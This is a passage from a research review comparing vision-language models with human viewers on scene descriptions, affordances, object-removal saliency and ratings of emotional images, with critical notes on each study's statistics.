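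People's and models' answers also varied differently across tasks. For each description, the team found the nearest descriptions in embedding space and calculated the share that answered the same task, which was 80% for both people and models. The share that answered any task in the same group, such as affordances, was 91% for people but only 82% for models. All 18 models showed a smaller rise between the two measures than people did.

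When a person's answer about where to sit resembled an answer to another question, that question was often another affordance question. The models' answers rarely had this pattern. The percentages for groups and single tasks aren't exactly comparable because the team used larger neighbourhoods for the groups, but this applies equally to people and models. People may think of sitting and walking as related in a way that the models' answers do not reflect. The models' long answers may also contain so much about the wording of each question that similarities between related tasks are harder to detect.

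### Have newer models improved?

Rosenberg and colleagues report that newer models do better on affect and sensory tasks but not on affordances, where there was the most room for improvement. They conclude that whatever makes VLMs better in general does not help with affordances. The table gives these trends as the change in HCD for an increase of one standard deviation in model age, so a positive number means that newer models are closer to people.

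| Task group | Trend | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory | 0.043 | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| Affect | 0.039 | 0.009 to 0.07 |
| Future | 0.028 | −0.002 to 0.06 |
| Affordances | 0.02 | −0.002 to 0.06 |
| General knowledge | −0.005 | −0.03 to 0.02 |

The interval for affordances just includes zero and the interval for affect just excludes it, but they overlap almost completely, so the data are compatible with the same rate of improvement on both. To show that affordances lag behind, the team would have to test the difference between the two trends, which, judging by the figures, would probably be far from significant. The trend for affordances may even be slightly larger than the table shows, because its interval is centred on 0.029, the same as for future tasks.

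The intervals are also probably too narrow. The regression used 2,430 scores, but these came from only 18 models, each with one release date. It included a random effect for tasks but not for models, so scores from the same model count as separate evidence about the effect of release date. With 18 models from six families, it is hard to be confident about any trend, including the improvement on affect.

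A result from the second experiment suggests that the newest models may be better. The most recent model from each family, given the human instructions for walking directions and sitting, had an average HCD of 0.16. The regression implies about 0.35 for affordances across all 18 models with the same instructions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first leaves out the task of listing what one might do in the scene. But that task would need an average score of about 0.7 to explain the whole difference, which would be extraordinarily high. Some improvement in newer models seems a more natural explanation for at least part of it.

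A trend of 0.03 per standard deviation of age would be slow compared with a gap of 0.18, so these results don't show that the gap is closing quickly. The experiment can't show whether models are improving more slowly on affordances than on other tasks.

Studies of newer models give mixed evidence, and none of them repeats the experiment. Wu and colleagues tested models released up to April 2026 and measured how much of the variance in average human answers each one explained. In experiments with images, GPT-4o explained 30% and GPT-5.2 47%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash explained 46% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 58%. The human benchmark was 95%. Newer models therefore give more humanlike answers to questions about pictures in general, but most of the improvement may come from size, since release date had no significant effect on the image results among models with public weights once the researchers controlled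 for the number of parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro did worst on physical reasoning, which is probably the topic closest to affordances.

The most direct evidence of a lasting problem is a small study by Sattigeri (2026), *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*. Sattigeri showed 19 objects with moving parts to eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, and asked what motion a robot should apply. The models got 3 to 9 right, and the more capable ones had the same difficulty as the others. When the question named the part to move, the models got 13 to 18 right. Choosing a motion for a robot is quite different from saying where one would sit, so this is weak evidence about scene descriptions, but it does show that general progress has not removed every difficulty with affordances.

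To settle the question, researchers would need to run the original 40 photographs and 15 tasks on current models, using the materials the team has posted. They should also check whether those models were trained on the published photographs and descriptions.

### Limits of the sample

Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that forty photographs are few for a claim about scenes in general. Because they averaged over the photographs before fitting the regression, their confidence intervals do not show how much the results might change with different pictures. A set with more staircases or fewer chairs could produce a different affordance gap. The affordance group contains only three tasks, and the team recommends testing a wider range.

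The human standard also has limits. Most participants lived in the United States, and people's sense of where it is safe to walk alone may well differ between countries. With only ten descriptions per photograph and task, one or two unusual answers can noticeably shift a photograph's human average. These errors should largely cancel out over 40 photographs, so they affect the score of a single photograph more than the comparison between groups.

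### Using models in place of participants

Based on these results, Rosenberg and colleagues advise psychologists who use VLMs in their research not to replace human descriptions with generated ones for affordance and sensory tasks. They consider general knowledge tasks safe to delegate to the models for many purposes, although even on these tasks the models' descriptions were not fully interchangeable with human ones.

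Affect and future tasks are harder to judge. The models' averages look good, so a model may be useful for estimating what people would typically say. But a researcher who replaces 100 participants with 100 answers from one model will get too little variation. Differences between conditions would look more statistically certain than with people, and the data would be nearly useless for studying how much people disagree.

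For ratings and multiple-choice questions, Wu and colleagues found a partial remedy in asking the model to predict the whole distribution of human answers instead of sampling its own answer repeatedly. This reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's median error on image experiments from 0.29 to 0.14, where 0 is a perfect match to the human distribution. The method doesn't directly apply to free descriptions, because they have no fixed list of answers to assign probabilities to.

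Results also depend on the prompt. On affect tasks, switching from the human instructions to the custom prompt changed HCD by 0.23, which is more than the affordance gap. Without human answers for comparison, a researcher can't tell which prompt gives the more humanlike result. Researchers therefore need to collect a small human sample first, for the same pictures and questions, even on tasks where models do well.

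## Which parts of the picture drive a description

A model's description can match a person's even if the two depend on different parts of the picture, so researchers also alter the picture to see whether the description changes. Two 2026 studies that did this seem to contradict each other. Murlidaran and Eckstein found that recent models describe complicated social scenes almost as well as the best human writers, whereas Wen and colleagues found a gap between people and every model they tested.

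Both studies come from Miguel Eckstein's laboratory at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They used the same prompt, which instructed models to give a one-sentence best guess at what might be happening and to leave out objects that did not help explain the scene. These instructions leave little room for descriptions to differ, so a good match on this task is compatible with the affordance gap in longer descriptions.

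### Social scenes from 2017 to 2025

Captioning models did well on MS-COCO years before they could describe social situations. Murlidaran, Wang and Eckstein (2021), in *Comparing Visual Reasoning in Humans and AI*, collected 500 film frames that viewers could understand only by reasoning about social interaction, and had OSCAR, one of the best captioning models of the time, describe them. They compared descriptions using BERTScore, rescaled so that unrelated sentences score about 0. On MS-COCO, OSCAR's captions scored 0.42 against human descriptions, while people scored 0.35 against one another. On the film frames, people scored 0.36 and OSCAR scored 0.21.

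The 2026 study covered four captioning systems published between 2017 and 2022 (UDC, M2M, OSCAR and OFA) and five general-purpose VLMs (GPT-4, Gemini, GPT4-o1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3). On MS-COCO, the captioning systems did about as well as the human descriptions ranked last in the vote, but on the film frames they did significantly worse than those. The VLMs came close to the top-ranked human descriptions on both sets, so the performance gap between simple and complicated scenes had disappeared.

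In one frame a nurse gives a boy an injection, and both of them are laughing. The 2017 model's caption was "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man." A GPT model from 2024 correctly described a medical professional injecting a young patient, but got the mood wrong, describing the patient as reacting energetically.

The newer models' training data might have included the films, or descriptions of them. Murlidaran and Eckstein therefore repeated the test on 100 similar pictures that had never been online when the models came out. The newer models again came close to people, so memorisation is an unlikely explanation.

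Another laboratory also found support using a different method. Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, asked GPT-4.1 to rate film frames and clips on 138 social features, such as personality traits and the quality of an interaction. They concluded that it rated individual features much as people do. The comparison used numerical ratings and so needed no embeddings, but most of the clips came from mainstream Hollywood films that may have been in the model's training data.

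### Five kinds of error

Murlidaran and Eckstein sorted the models' errors into five types. They counted an object as relevant if it was in the picture and the best human description mentioned it. The table gives the average similarity between the models' descriptions and the best human one for each type of error.

| Error | What goes wrong | Example | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.71 |
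| Spatial dependence | The description depends on different parts of the picture from people's | Found by masking | 0.56 |
| Scene understanding | The model recognises a relevant object but leaves it out | Gemini recognised a hospital ward but did not mention it | 0.47 |
| Recognition | The model names an object wrongly | Gemini took a wall lamp for a second gun | 0.41 |
| Detection | The model misses a relevant object | UDC missed a flashlight | 0.41 |
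| Hallucination | The model mentions an object that is not there | UDC mentioned a frisbee | 0.38 |

Similarity fell more when a description invented or misnamed an object than when it left one out, and it fell least when descriptions depended on different parts of the picture.

The researchers had to diagnose errors differently in older and newer models. The older systems contained an object detector, whose output showed what the system had found. The newer ones are closed, so the researchers asked follow-up questions, such as whether there was an object in the hands of the person next to a wall. Such a question directs the model to the right place, so a model that had first overlooked the object might find it when asked, and the method would then record an omission instead of a detection error. The distinction between these two errors is therefore unreliable for the newer models, but this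 matters little because they rarely made either.

### Covering a third of the picture

To detect spatial dependence errors, the researchers covered about a third of each picture with a black, soft-edged patch in one of three positions. Sixty people described the 600 masked pictures, and nobody saw more than one version of a picture. The researchers compared each person's description with the best human description of the unmasked picture, and each model's description with its own description of the unmasked picture. A low similarity meant that the covered part had mattered.

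Each picture gave three similarity scores for people and three for each model. The researchers correlated the two sets and recorded an error if the correlation was two standard deviations below the average correlation among people. Only this type of error remained common in the newer models. It became less frequent from older to newer models on the film frames but stayed at about the same level on MS-COCO.

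Three scores are very few for a correlation. If a model's scores were unrelated to people's and both were normally distributed, the correlation would still be above 0.87 for one picture in six. The cut-off may also have been lenient. For example, if correlations among people averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.7, only a model with a correlation below −0.9 would have made an error. The flat rate on MS-COCO could be mostly noise, since it would be surprising if a 2017 captioning system and Gemini 3 relied on the same parts of pictures as people to the same degree. Noise is a less convincing explanation for the decline on film frames.

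The 2021 study had found a much larger difference with the same kind of mask on 46 film frames. The average effect of the masks on each picture correlated at 0.87 between two groups of people, but at only 0.045 between people and OSCAR. The correlation between the two groups is probably partly due to the design, because the researchers compared both groups' descriptions with the same five descriptions of each unmasked picture. If those five were unusual for a picture, both groups would have scored low on it.

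The 2021 paper also concludes that masks affected OSCAR less than people, because OSCAR's masked captions scored 0.42 and people's scored 0.27. But the masks probably affected OSCAR more. People's descriptions of whole film frames scored only 0.36 against one another, so the masks lowered their score by about 0.09. OSCAR's captions were compared with its own earlier captions and would have scored 1 if the masks had changed nothing, so the masks lowered its score by about 0.58.

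Murlidaran and Eckstein speculate that the lasting spatial dependence errors and the affordance gap both come from difficulty reasoning about bodies in three-dimensional space. But the task in their study was to say what was happening in the scene, which often requires no judgement about what a body could do there.

### Removing one object at a time

Wen and colleagues removed single objects from scenes and filled in the background, so that viewers saw an ordinary picture. A black patch would have hidden everything behind it and made it obvious that something was missing. GPT-4o listed the objects in each scene, a segmentation program outlined them, and an image generator painted them out. Fourteen people checked that the objects had disappeared. The team did not remove backgrounds such as the sky or anything that filled more than 30% of the picture.

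Removing three to six objects from each of 307 scenes, one at a time, produced 1,306 altered versions. The 227 participants wrote 16,603 usable descriptions, about ten per picture, and nobody saw two versions of the same scene. Nineteen models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote five descriptions of each picture.

The team's score, counterfactual semantic saliency (CSS), measures how much the descriptions change when an object *o* disappears:

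CSS(o) = 1 − (1/N²) × Σⱼ Σₖ cos(dⱼ, d′ₖ)

Here d₁ to d_N are the embeddings of N descriptions of the original picture, and d′₁ to d′_N are the embeddings of N descriptions of the altered one. The formula gives one minus the average cosine similarity between each embedding in the first set and each in the second.

Suppose a model describes a picture of a picnic twice, then twice more with the basket removed. Comparing each original description with each new one gives four cosines. If these are 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, their average is 0.8 and the basket's CSS is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. If removing the dog instead gives cosines of 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the dog's CSS is 0.4. The dog is then the critical object for this model. If people's descriptions change most without the basket, their critical object differs from the model's.

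CSS is usually above 0 even for an object that nobody notices, because two descriptions of the same picture are rarely identical. If descriptions of the unedited picnic picture had an average cosine of 0.85 with one another, removing an irrelevant napkin would give a CSS of about 0.15. This offset hardly affects the ranking of objects within a scene, but it means that the sizes of people's and models' scores are not comparable, so the team compared rankings.

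To set a human benchmark, the team split the people who had described each altered picture into two groups of about five. The two groups agreed on the critical object in 73% of scenes, and the models agreed with the first group in 57% to 65%. Given the number of objects per scene, random guessing would succeed 25% of the time, so the models' margin over chance was between two thirds and five sixths of the human margin.

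The full rankings gave a similar result. The team compared them with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of objects that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau was 0.58 between the groups of people and 0.37 to 0.51 between models and people. If there were no ties, the groups of people agreed on the order of 79% of pairs, and models agreed with people on about 69% to 76%.

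The figure for humans may be somewhat too high, because the team split the descriptions of the altered pictures but seems to have compared both groups with the same ten descriptions of the original. If those ten happened to focus on the dog, removing it would look important in both groups. Using separate descriptions of the original for each group would show how much this matters.

Some scenes have no clear critical object, so the team also sorted the scenes by how consistently individual people pointed to the same object.

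| Consistency of human judgements | Models agree with people | Two groups of people agree |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter of scenes | 34% | 29% |
| Second quarter | 51% | 65% |
| Third quarter | 74% | 99% |
| Highest quarter | 92% | 100% |

The models did no worse than people on scenes where people disagreed, and worse on all the others, so ambiguous scenes do not explain the gap. But the team used the same descriptions to sort the scenes and to measure human agreement, which inflates the human figures for scenes with high agreement and lowers them for scenes with low agreement. The models' figures are more informative. When nearly everyone's description depended most on the same object, the models' descriptions usually did too.

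Models did better in an earlier experiment. In *Scene Understanding Maps*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2025) removed objects from 38 pictures of complex human behaviour. The model's critical object matched people's in 73.5% of the pictures, compared with 12.5% by chance. The abstract gives no figure for agreement between groups of people, and with so few pictures the margin of error is about 7 points. The choice of scenes may also matter, because a picture of people doing something together often has one object that shows what is happening.

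### Size, position, contrast and people

Wen and colleagues tested four possible reasons for the gap by correlating CSS, across the 1,306 removals, with the object's size, how close it was to the centre, how much it stood out in brightness, colour and orientation, and whether it was a person. The models' scores depended more than people's on the first three and less on whether the object was a person. The pattern held when the team used a different program to remove the objects. It mostly held with two other embedding models, though with one of them fewer vision-language models differed from people on contrast.

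The team then asked which of these differences could explain why models disagreed with people about the critical object. The more a model relied on size, the less often it agreed with people (correlation −0.61 across the 19 models, p = 0.02). The correlations for the other attributes were not significant, at −0.37 for people, −0.23 for position and −0.15 for contrast. The paper seems to have swapped the p-values for people and contrast, because the stronger correlation has the higher p-value, but neither correlation would be significant with either value.

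Wen and colleagues call size the main driver of the gap, but this result doesn't support so strong a claim. They tested four factors with one-tailed tests, and a standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125. The p-value here is 0.02. The correlation is also across models, so it suggests that reliance on size accounts for about 38% of the variation in how closely models agree with people, but it doesn't show why even the best model falls short.

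The result about people comes from captions that mention people who are not in the picture. In *NOBODY Was There*, Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026) examined the 664 of the same pictures that showed no person. Across 22 open models, 48.8% of captions for these pictures mentioned a person, compared with 12.5% of human captions. The models mentioned visible people about as often as humans did. They tended to describe a scene of objects as something somebody was doing, especially if the objects were tableware, tools or devices.

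If a model's caption for a laid table mentions a diner whether or not there is one, removing the diner changes the caption very little. The diner then gets a low CSS, and the model looks insensitive to people. So the low CSS for people does not mean that the models overlooked them.

The team also trained the 22 models on pairs of captions to prefer those that did not mention absent people. In the 14 models that had not been used to create the pairs, the share of person-free pictures whose captions mentioned a person fell from 46% to 10%, slightly below the human rate. Sensitivity to people rose in all 22 models. Training changed only the language model, not the image encoder, so the encoder must already have supplied enough information to tell whether anyone was there, and the difference arose when the model turned that information into a sentence. Simply telling one model not to mention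 absent people reduced its rate only from 65% to 45%.

Part of the original difference may be statistical. Wen and colleagues used ten human descriptions per picture but five model descriptions, and averaging more descriptions reduces noise and so raises correlations. Madinei and colleagues report that the human sensitivity to people drops to 0.24 with one caption per picture instead of about ten. The unequal numbers can't explain the result on size, where the models had the stronger correlation despite having fewer descriptions.

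### How the same sentence can depend on different things

Two people can describe a picture identically while relying on different parts of it. If both write "A family is celebrating a birthday", one because of the cake and the other because of the paper hats, comparing their descriptions gives a perfect score. With the cake removed, only the second person still writes about a birthday. Most scenes contain several clues to the same conclusion, which is how models can match the best human descriptions in one study and disagree with people about the critical object in the other.

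The two studies are therefore compatible. Both found that models and people sometimes depend on different parts of a picture. Murlidaran and Eckstein emphasize how little this difference affects the final sentence, while Wen and colleagues emphasize how often it happens.

People and models can also reach similar accuracy in different ways when judging social behaviour. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people and 26 models could tell from 20-second clips of conversations if the two speakers already knew each other. With video, the majority vote of the human viewers was right 72% of the time and the best model 67%, a difference that was not significant with only 96 clips. But the model answered "strangers" far too often, getting 92% of the strangers right and only 42% of the acquaintances. Adding the picture to the sound raised the average person's accuracy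 from 56% to 61%, while the best score among the models stayed at 67%.

A model's description is harder to interpret when it doesn't change. In one of Wen and colleagues' scenes, people's descriptions changed most when a fishing rod was removed, because the remaining equipment then looked like rubbish. The rod was not the critical object for any of the 19 models. Wen and colleagues attribute this to a much larger white bird in the picture, but also suggest that models could often infer the missing object from its surroundings. A low CSS can mean that the model ignored the rod in the first place, inferred a fishing trip from the other equipment, or described a rod that was no longer visible.

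If a model still infers the fishing trip after the rod is removed, it may be doing better than people did, yet the score counts this as unlike them. Wen and colleagues think this kind of inference explains why models with extended reasoning agreed with people no more than other models did. Reporting the removed rod, however, would be an error. Counting how many unchanged descriptions still mention the removed object would help separate the two cases.

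Newer models do appear to make the error. Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, removed one essential part from an object in a photograph, such as the handlebar of a bicycle, and asked directly whether the part was visible. In October 2026, nine current models correctly answered "no" for 40% to 70% of the 452 edited pictures. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol 47%. On the unedited photographs, the models were right at least 94% of the time. Human annotators were right on 98% of the edited pictures, though the researchers had kept only pictures that most annotators got right.

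A missing handlebar is a stronger test than a missing fishing rod, because bicycles nearly always have handlebars. Even so, the result makes it hard to attribute every unchanged description to clever inference. In one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, the researchers could distinguish edited from original pictures better using the model's internal activity than using its answers. The information may therefore be present in the model but missing from its answers, as with the absent people, although the internal signal might only reflect traces of the editing.

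Examining a model's attention is not yet a substitute for changing the pictures. Wen and colleagues mapped the regions Qwen3-VL-4B attended to while writing, and the maps ranked objects in nearly the opposite order to CSS more often than in the same order. Attention that resembles human gaze also does not show that a model looks at pictures as people do. Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, trained four small captioning models and compared their attention with the eye movements of 49 students. The two models that matched human gaze best changed their attention less than people did when the task changed.

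Human gaze seems related to what CSS measures. According to *How the Curious Mind Uses Free-Viewing Eye Movements to Maximize Scene Understanding*, people who are free to look anywhere tend to look at other people and at the objects whose removal most changes how viewers interpret the scene. Murlidaran, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Look Where We Look*, gave a VLM blurred peripheral vision like a person's and trained a second network to choose where the VLM should look next to describe the scene accurately. Without any training on human eye movements, the system looked at people, text and relevant objects in roughly the same proportions as humans do. The largest remaining difference was that it looked at people less often.

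## Ratings of emotional images compared with human norms

What viewers feel when they see a picture can differ from what the people in it feel. In a photograph of a bully grinning at his victim, the bully looks amused, but most viewers would feel anger. A model could therefore read every face correctly and still misjudge what viewers would feel.

Studies of both questions mostly use numerical scales or fixed lists of emotions, which lose the detail of free descriptions. On affect tasks, models given a well-chosen prompt wrote descriptions close to people's, though more positive overall.

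### Image sets with human norms

To evoke emotions such as fear or happiness in volunteers, psychologists need pictures with known effects. They ask 40 to 70 people to rate each picture in a set and publish the average ratings, called norms. Researchers can compare a model's ratings of the same pictures with these norms.

*Visual Affect Analysis* (Nowicki, Marciniak and colleagues, 2026) used three such sets. The International Affective Picture System (IAPS) and the Nencki Affective Picture System (NAPS) contain photographs of people, animals, objects and places, from pleasant landscapes to mutilated bodies. The Library of AI-Generated Affective Images (LAI-GAI) contains pictures generated to evoke 12 particular emotions.

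The team tested five closed models from OpenAI and Google and 11 open ones, mostly in late 2025, and added newer models in March 2026. Each model first named the emotion that a picture would evoke most strongly in an average person. Seven models also rated how strongly the picture would evoke each emotion, along with valence and arousal. No model was given human ratings as examples.

| | IAPS | NAPS | LAI-GAI |
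|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures | 692 | 504 | 480 |
| Raters per picture | 60 | 39 to 44 | 50 to 70 |
| Emotions to choose from | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Best score for naming the emotion | 69% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 84% (Gemini 3 Flash) | 75% (Gemma 3 27B) |
| Average correlation with human ratings, seven models | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| The same for Gemini 3 Flash | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 |

### Naming the strongest emotion

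The naming score is a weighted F1, which averages the emotions' F1 scores in proportion to their number of pictures. Each F1 combines precision and recall, and a low value of either lowers it. For surprise, precision is the share of the model's "surprise" answers that were right, and recall is the share of surprising pictures that it named correctly. On IAPS, people rated surprise highest for 61 pictures. Gemini 3 Flash answered "surprise" 13 times and was right four times, so its precision was 31%, its recall 7% and its F1 11%.

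Happiness had the highest average rating for more than half the pictures in IAPS and NAPS. A model that always answered "happiness" would be right about 54% of the time on IAPS, but its weighted F1 would be only 38%. The best models have a far higher weighted F1. The paper gives no human benchmark for this score because it does not estimate how often a second group of 60 people would rate the same emotion highest on average.

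Such a benchmark might explain why the newer models, which reason before answering, beat their predecessors on IAPS and NAPS but did worse on LAI-GAI. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 70% on LAI-GAI and Gemini 3 Flash 61%. Nowicki and colleagues suggest that long reasoning may lead models to second-guess simple pictures, though they did not test this.

The scores for single emotions suggest another explanation. People rated joy highest for 150 of the 480 pictures, and Gemini 3 Flash identified only 17% of these, compared with 41% for its predecessor. This difference accounts for nearly all of the drop in the overall score. Precision and recall imply that Gemini 3 Flash chose "attachment love" or "nurturant love" for about 103 pictures, although people had rated one of these highest for only 22. At least 81 of these choices were therefore wrong, and many were presumably for pictures that people had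 rated highest for joy. If people rated a photograph of a mother with her baby at 5.9 for joy and 5.7 for nurturant love, for example, a model that answered "nurturant love" would get no credit.

Anger was among the hardest emotions to name, with average F1 scores of about 12% on IAPS and NAPS. But it was the top emotion for only 22 pictures in IAPS, 14 in LAI-GAI and seven in NAPS, so one picture in NAPS changes recall for anger by 14 percentage points. None of the newer closed models identified anger in any of the seven NAPS pictures, while GLM-4.1V, a small open model, identified it in three.

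The models are better at anger than these scores suggest. Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of how much anger each picture would evoke correlated with people's at 0.84 on both IAPS and NAPS. Anger is rarely the strongest feeling a still picture evokes, since it usually depends on knowing who did what to whom. The models seem able to predict which pictures would make people angrier, but not when anger would be stronger than sadness or disgust.

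### Predicting the ratings

Correlations show whether a model ranks and spaces the pictures as people do, even if its ratings are too high overall. The table gives correlations for five scales, with the agreement between two halves of the human raters for comparison. The team's copy of the NAPS norms contained only averages, so there is no agreement figure for NAPS.

| Scale | IAPS, seven-model average | IAPS, Gemini 3 Flash | IAPS, two halves of raters | NAPS, seven-model average | NAPS, Gemini 3 Flash |
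|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Fear | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Anger | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Arousal | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Surprise | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.82 |

The high correlations for valence are consistent with *Artificial Intelligence Can Emulate Human Normative Judgments on Emotional Visual Scenes* (Romeo and Testolin, 2025), which found that models' ratings of a standardised image set correlated well with average human ratings. Romeo and Testolin concluded that a system can learn to judge emotional content by training on pictures paired with descriptions, without any training on human emotional reactions.

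Surprise depends on what a viewer expected, which the picture may not show. Nowicki and colleagues also attribute some of the mismatch to the rating forms. People rated an IAPS picture of two nude men as very surprising, perhaps because the form lacked a more fitting label, such as sexual arousal.

Arousal is the models' most persistent weakness. On LAI-GAI the seven models averaged only 0.44, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best model overall, got 0.39. People also disagree about arousal, and the two halves of the LAI-GAI raters correlated at only 0.69. Nowicki and colleagues treat this figure as the ceiling and calculate that Gemini 3 Flash reached 56% of the ceiling on LAI-GAI and 68% on IAPS.

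Comparing the models with the agreement between two halves of the raters makes the models look better than they are, because each half's average contains noise and a perfect predictor of the average person's arousal would not. On LAI-GAI, such a predictor would correlate with the norms at 0.83 if the published 0.69 already includes a correction for the smaller groups, and at 0.90 if it doesn't. Gemini 3 Flash's correlation is 43% to 47% of that maximum on LAI-GAI and about 60% on IAPS.

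The word "aroused" may be part of the problem. LAI-GAI had separate scales for "calm" and "aroused", and on "calm" the split-half agreement among raters was 0.96 and the models averaged 0.84. People seem to share an idea of a calming picture but not of an arousing one. Some raters may have taken "aroused" to mean excited, and others tense or sexually aroused, and a model has no information about which meaning was most common in a sample.

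Newer models have not solved the problem. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compared the arousal ratings of 17 models with human averages for 900 pictures. The correlation was about 0.70 for Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 0.68 for GPT-5.6 Luna Pro. Gemini 3.8 Flash's correlation was barely higher than Gemini 3 Flash's (0.68), although its average error was lower (0.80 points, compared with 0.99).

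### Exaggerated ratings

Models also tend to overestimate how strongly people react. In the experiment by Nowicki and colleagues, the average error was about 0.9 points on the seven-point scales of NAPS and LAI-GAI. On the nine-point scales of IAPS, the average error was 1.3 points, and the error for arousal was 2.0 points.

In the 2026 comparison of 17 models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna Pro exaggerated the differences in arousal between pictures. When the human averages for two pictures were one point apart, Claude Opus 5's ratings differed by about 1.19 points on average and GPT-5.6 Luna Pro's by 1.35. The models' ratings were also more spread out than the norms, which is expected because averages over many people vary less than one person's ratings. But averaging doesn't explain the exaggerated differences. If everyone rated every picture, the difference between a person's ratings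 of two such pictures would average exactly one point, because the norm is the mean of everyone's ratings.

Adding one sentence to the prompt, telling the model to use the top of the scale sparingly, reduces the error in some models. When Nowicki and colleagues did this, Gemma 3 27B's average error on IAPS fell from 1.41 to 1.17, but Qwen 2.5 VL 7B did slightly worse. A researcher would therefore have to check the effect for each model.

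### Spread, background and filters

An average rating can hide disagreement, as when a picture amuses half of its viewers and disgusts the rest. Comparing the spread of a model's ratings with the spread of people's would show whether the model captures this disagreement. Nowicki and colleagues collected 50 ratings per picture and scale from each model, about as many as there were human raters, but left this comparison to future work. Their experiment therefore shows how well models match average human ratings, but not whether they match the variation among people.

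Even if the models' ratings varied as much as people's, this would be hard to interpret. The team set the models' temperature, which controls how random their answers are, to 0.5. A higher setting would produce more varied ratings without giving the models any more information about people. A better test would be whether the models' answers vary most on the pictures people disagree about most. Wu and colleagues found that models' answers varied less than people's in psychology experiments, which gives little reason for optimism.

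Nowicki and colleagues tested whether information about the rater helps models predict individual differences. They gave Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash each LAI-GAI rater's age, gender, country and mood before viewing, and asked for the rating of an average person with that profile. The full profile improved predictions of arousal, by 0.34 standard deviations of the error for Gemma and 0.12 for Gemini, but for fear and excitement it improved one model's predictions and worsened the other's. With demographic details alone, predictions mostly got worse, and Gemma's error on sadness rose by 0.27 standard deviations. The models may have relied on stereotypes about age groups or countries. These details may also be only weakly related to how a person reacts to a picture, in which case no model could gain much from them.

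Older closed models also refused to rate some of the strongest pictures. Gemini 2.5 Flash blocked 88, including nudity, corpses and predators eating their prey, and GPT-4.1 blocked 34, all with sexual content or nudity. GPT-5.4 and the Gemini 3 models blocked none. The main conclusions held in a comparison limited to pictures that the older models had accepted. Newer models don't always refuse less, however. Santavirta and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 refused sexual film scenes that GPT-4 Turbo had rated. A researcher who depends on a closed model can therefore lose the pictures that evoke the strongest feelings, and can't predict which ones the next version will refuse.

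### Why another study found models poor at emotion

In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Emotion Recognition*, Bhattacharyya and Wang (2025) concluded that models are poor at predicting the emotions images evoke. They tested GPT-4o and six open models on five image collections, with seven or eight emotions to choose from. GPT-4o's weighted F1 ranged from 64% on the easiest collection to 20% on a set of abstract paintings.

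The researchers deliberately chose harder pictures. For the two largest collections, they trained an image classifier on the emotion labels and kept only pictures that it misclassified or classified with less than 80% confidence. This selects difficult pictures, but also mislabelled ones, which a good classifier will often appear to get wrong. Wrong labels are a real risk because the makers of many such collections searched the internet for an emotion word and kept the results. A search for "fear", for example, may return a picture of a frightened person that doesn't frighten viewers.

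The researchers then checked about 500 of the models' errors by hand. When the model had confused a positive emotion with a negative one, the human judges usually agreed with the dataset's label, so most of these were real mistakes. When the model's answer matched the label in both valence and arousal and differed only in the exact emotion, such as anger instead of fear, the judges preferred the model's answer more often than the label. The models did worst on abstract paintings, even though people agreed more about these than about any other collection, so the labels do not explain the poor results there.

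The results also depended heavily on the prompt. Listing the negative emotions first lowered the scores of the open models but not of GPT-4o. When the researchers gave no list of emotions and matched each model's own word to the nearest label, every model did worse, and GPT-4o gave a positive emotion for 51% of the negative pictures instead of 25%. A pessimistic persona led models to assign negative emotions, most often sadness, to nearly every picture.

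Nowicki and colleagues, by contrast, tried 13 changes to their rating prompt on two open models, such as removing the definition of the emotion or telling the model that it was a psychologist, a man or a woman. The average correlation never changed by more than 0.03. The two results are compatible, because a model that gives gloomy answers when told to be a pessimist is following its instructions, whereas a new job title gives it no reason to change its ratings. The effect of the list of labels is more serious, because a person's feeling about a picture should not depend on the order of the options.

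The difference between the studies also reflects improvements in the models. Four of the open models in the 2025 study belong to the LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen-VL generation, and two LLaVA models of similar age came last on all three image sets in the naming task of Nowicki and colleagues.

### People in the picture

Judging what a person in a photograph feels requires looking at their posture and situation as well as their face. The EMOTIC dataset contains 23,788 people in 18,316 photographs, and about a quarter of their faces are not visible. Annotators marked which of 26 emotions each person seemed to feel, but could not know what the person actually felt.

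In *Contextual Emotion Recognition using Large Vision Language Models*, Etesam, Yalçın and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of inferring emotions from images. In the first, a captioning program described the image and a language model inferred the emotions from the caption alone. With an ordinary captioning program and GPT-4, this gave an F1 of 22%, barely above the 19% from drawing six labels at random in proportion to their frequency. A typical caption describes what a person is doing but omits cues such as slumped shoulders. In the second, a VLM received the image itself. After fine-tuning on EMOTIC, even with a small training set, LLaVA outperformed systems built for the task.

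Low scores on EMOTIC are hard to interpret because only three people annotated each picture in the test set. A model loses points for answering "anticipation" if all three happened to choose "engagement". The sets with 40 or more raters per picture are a much more reliable standard.

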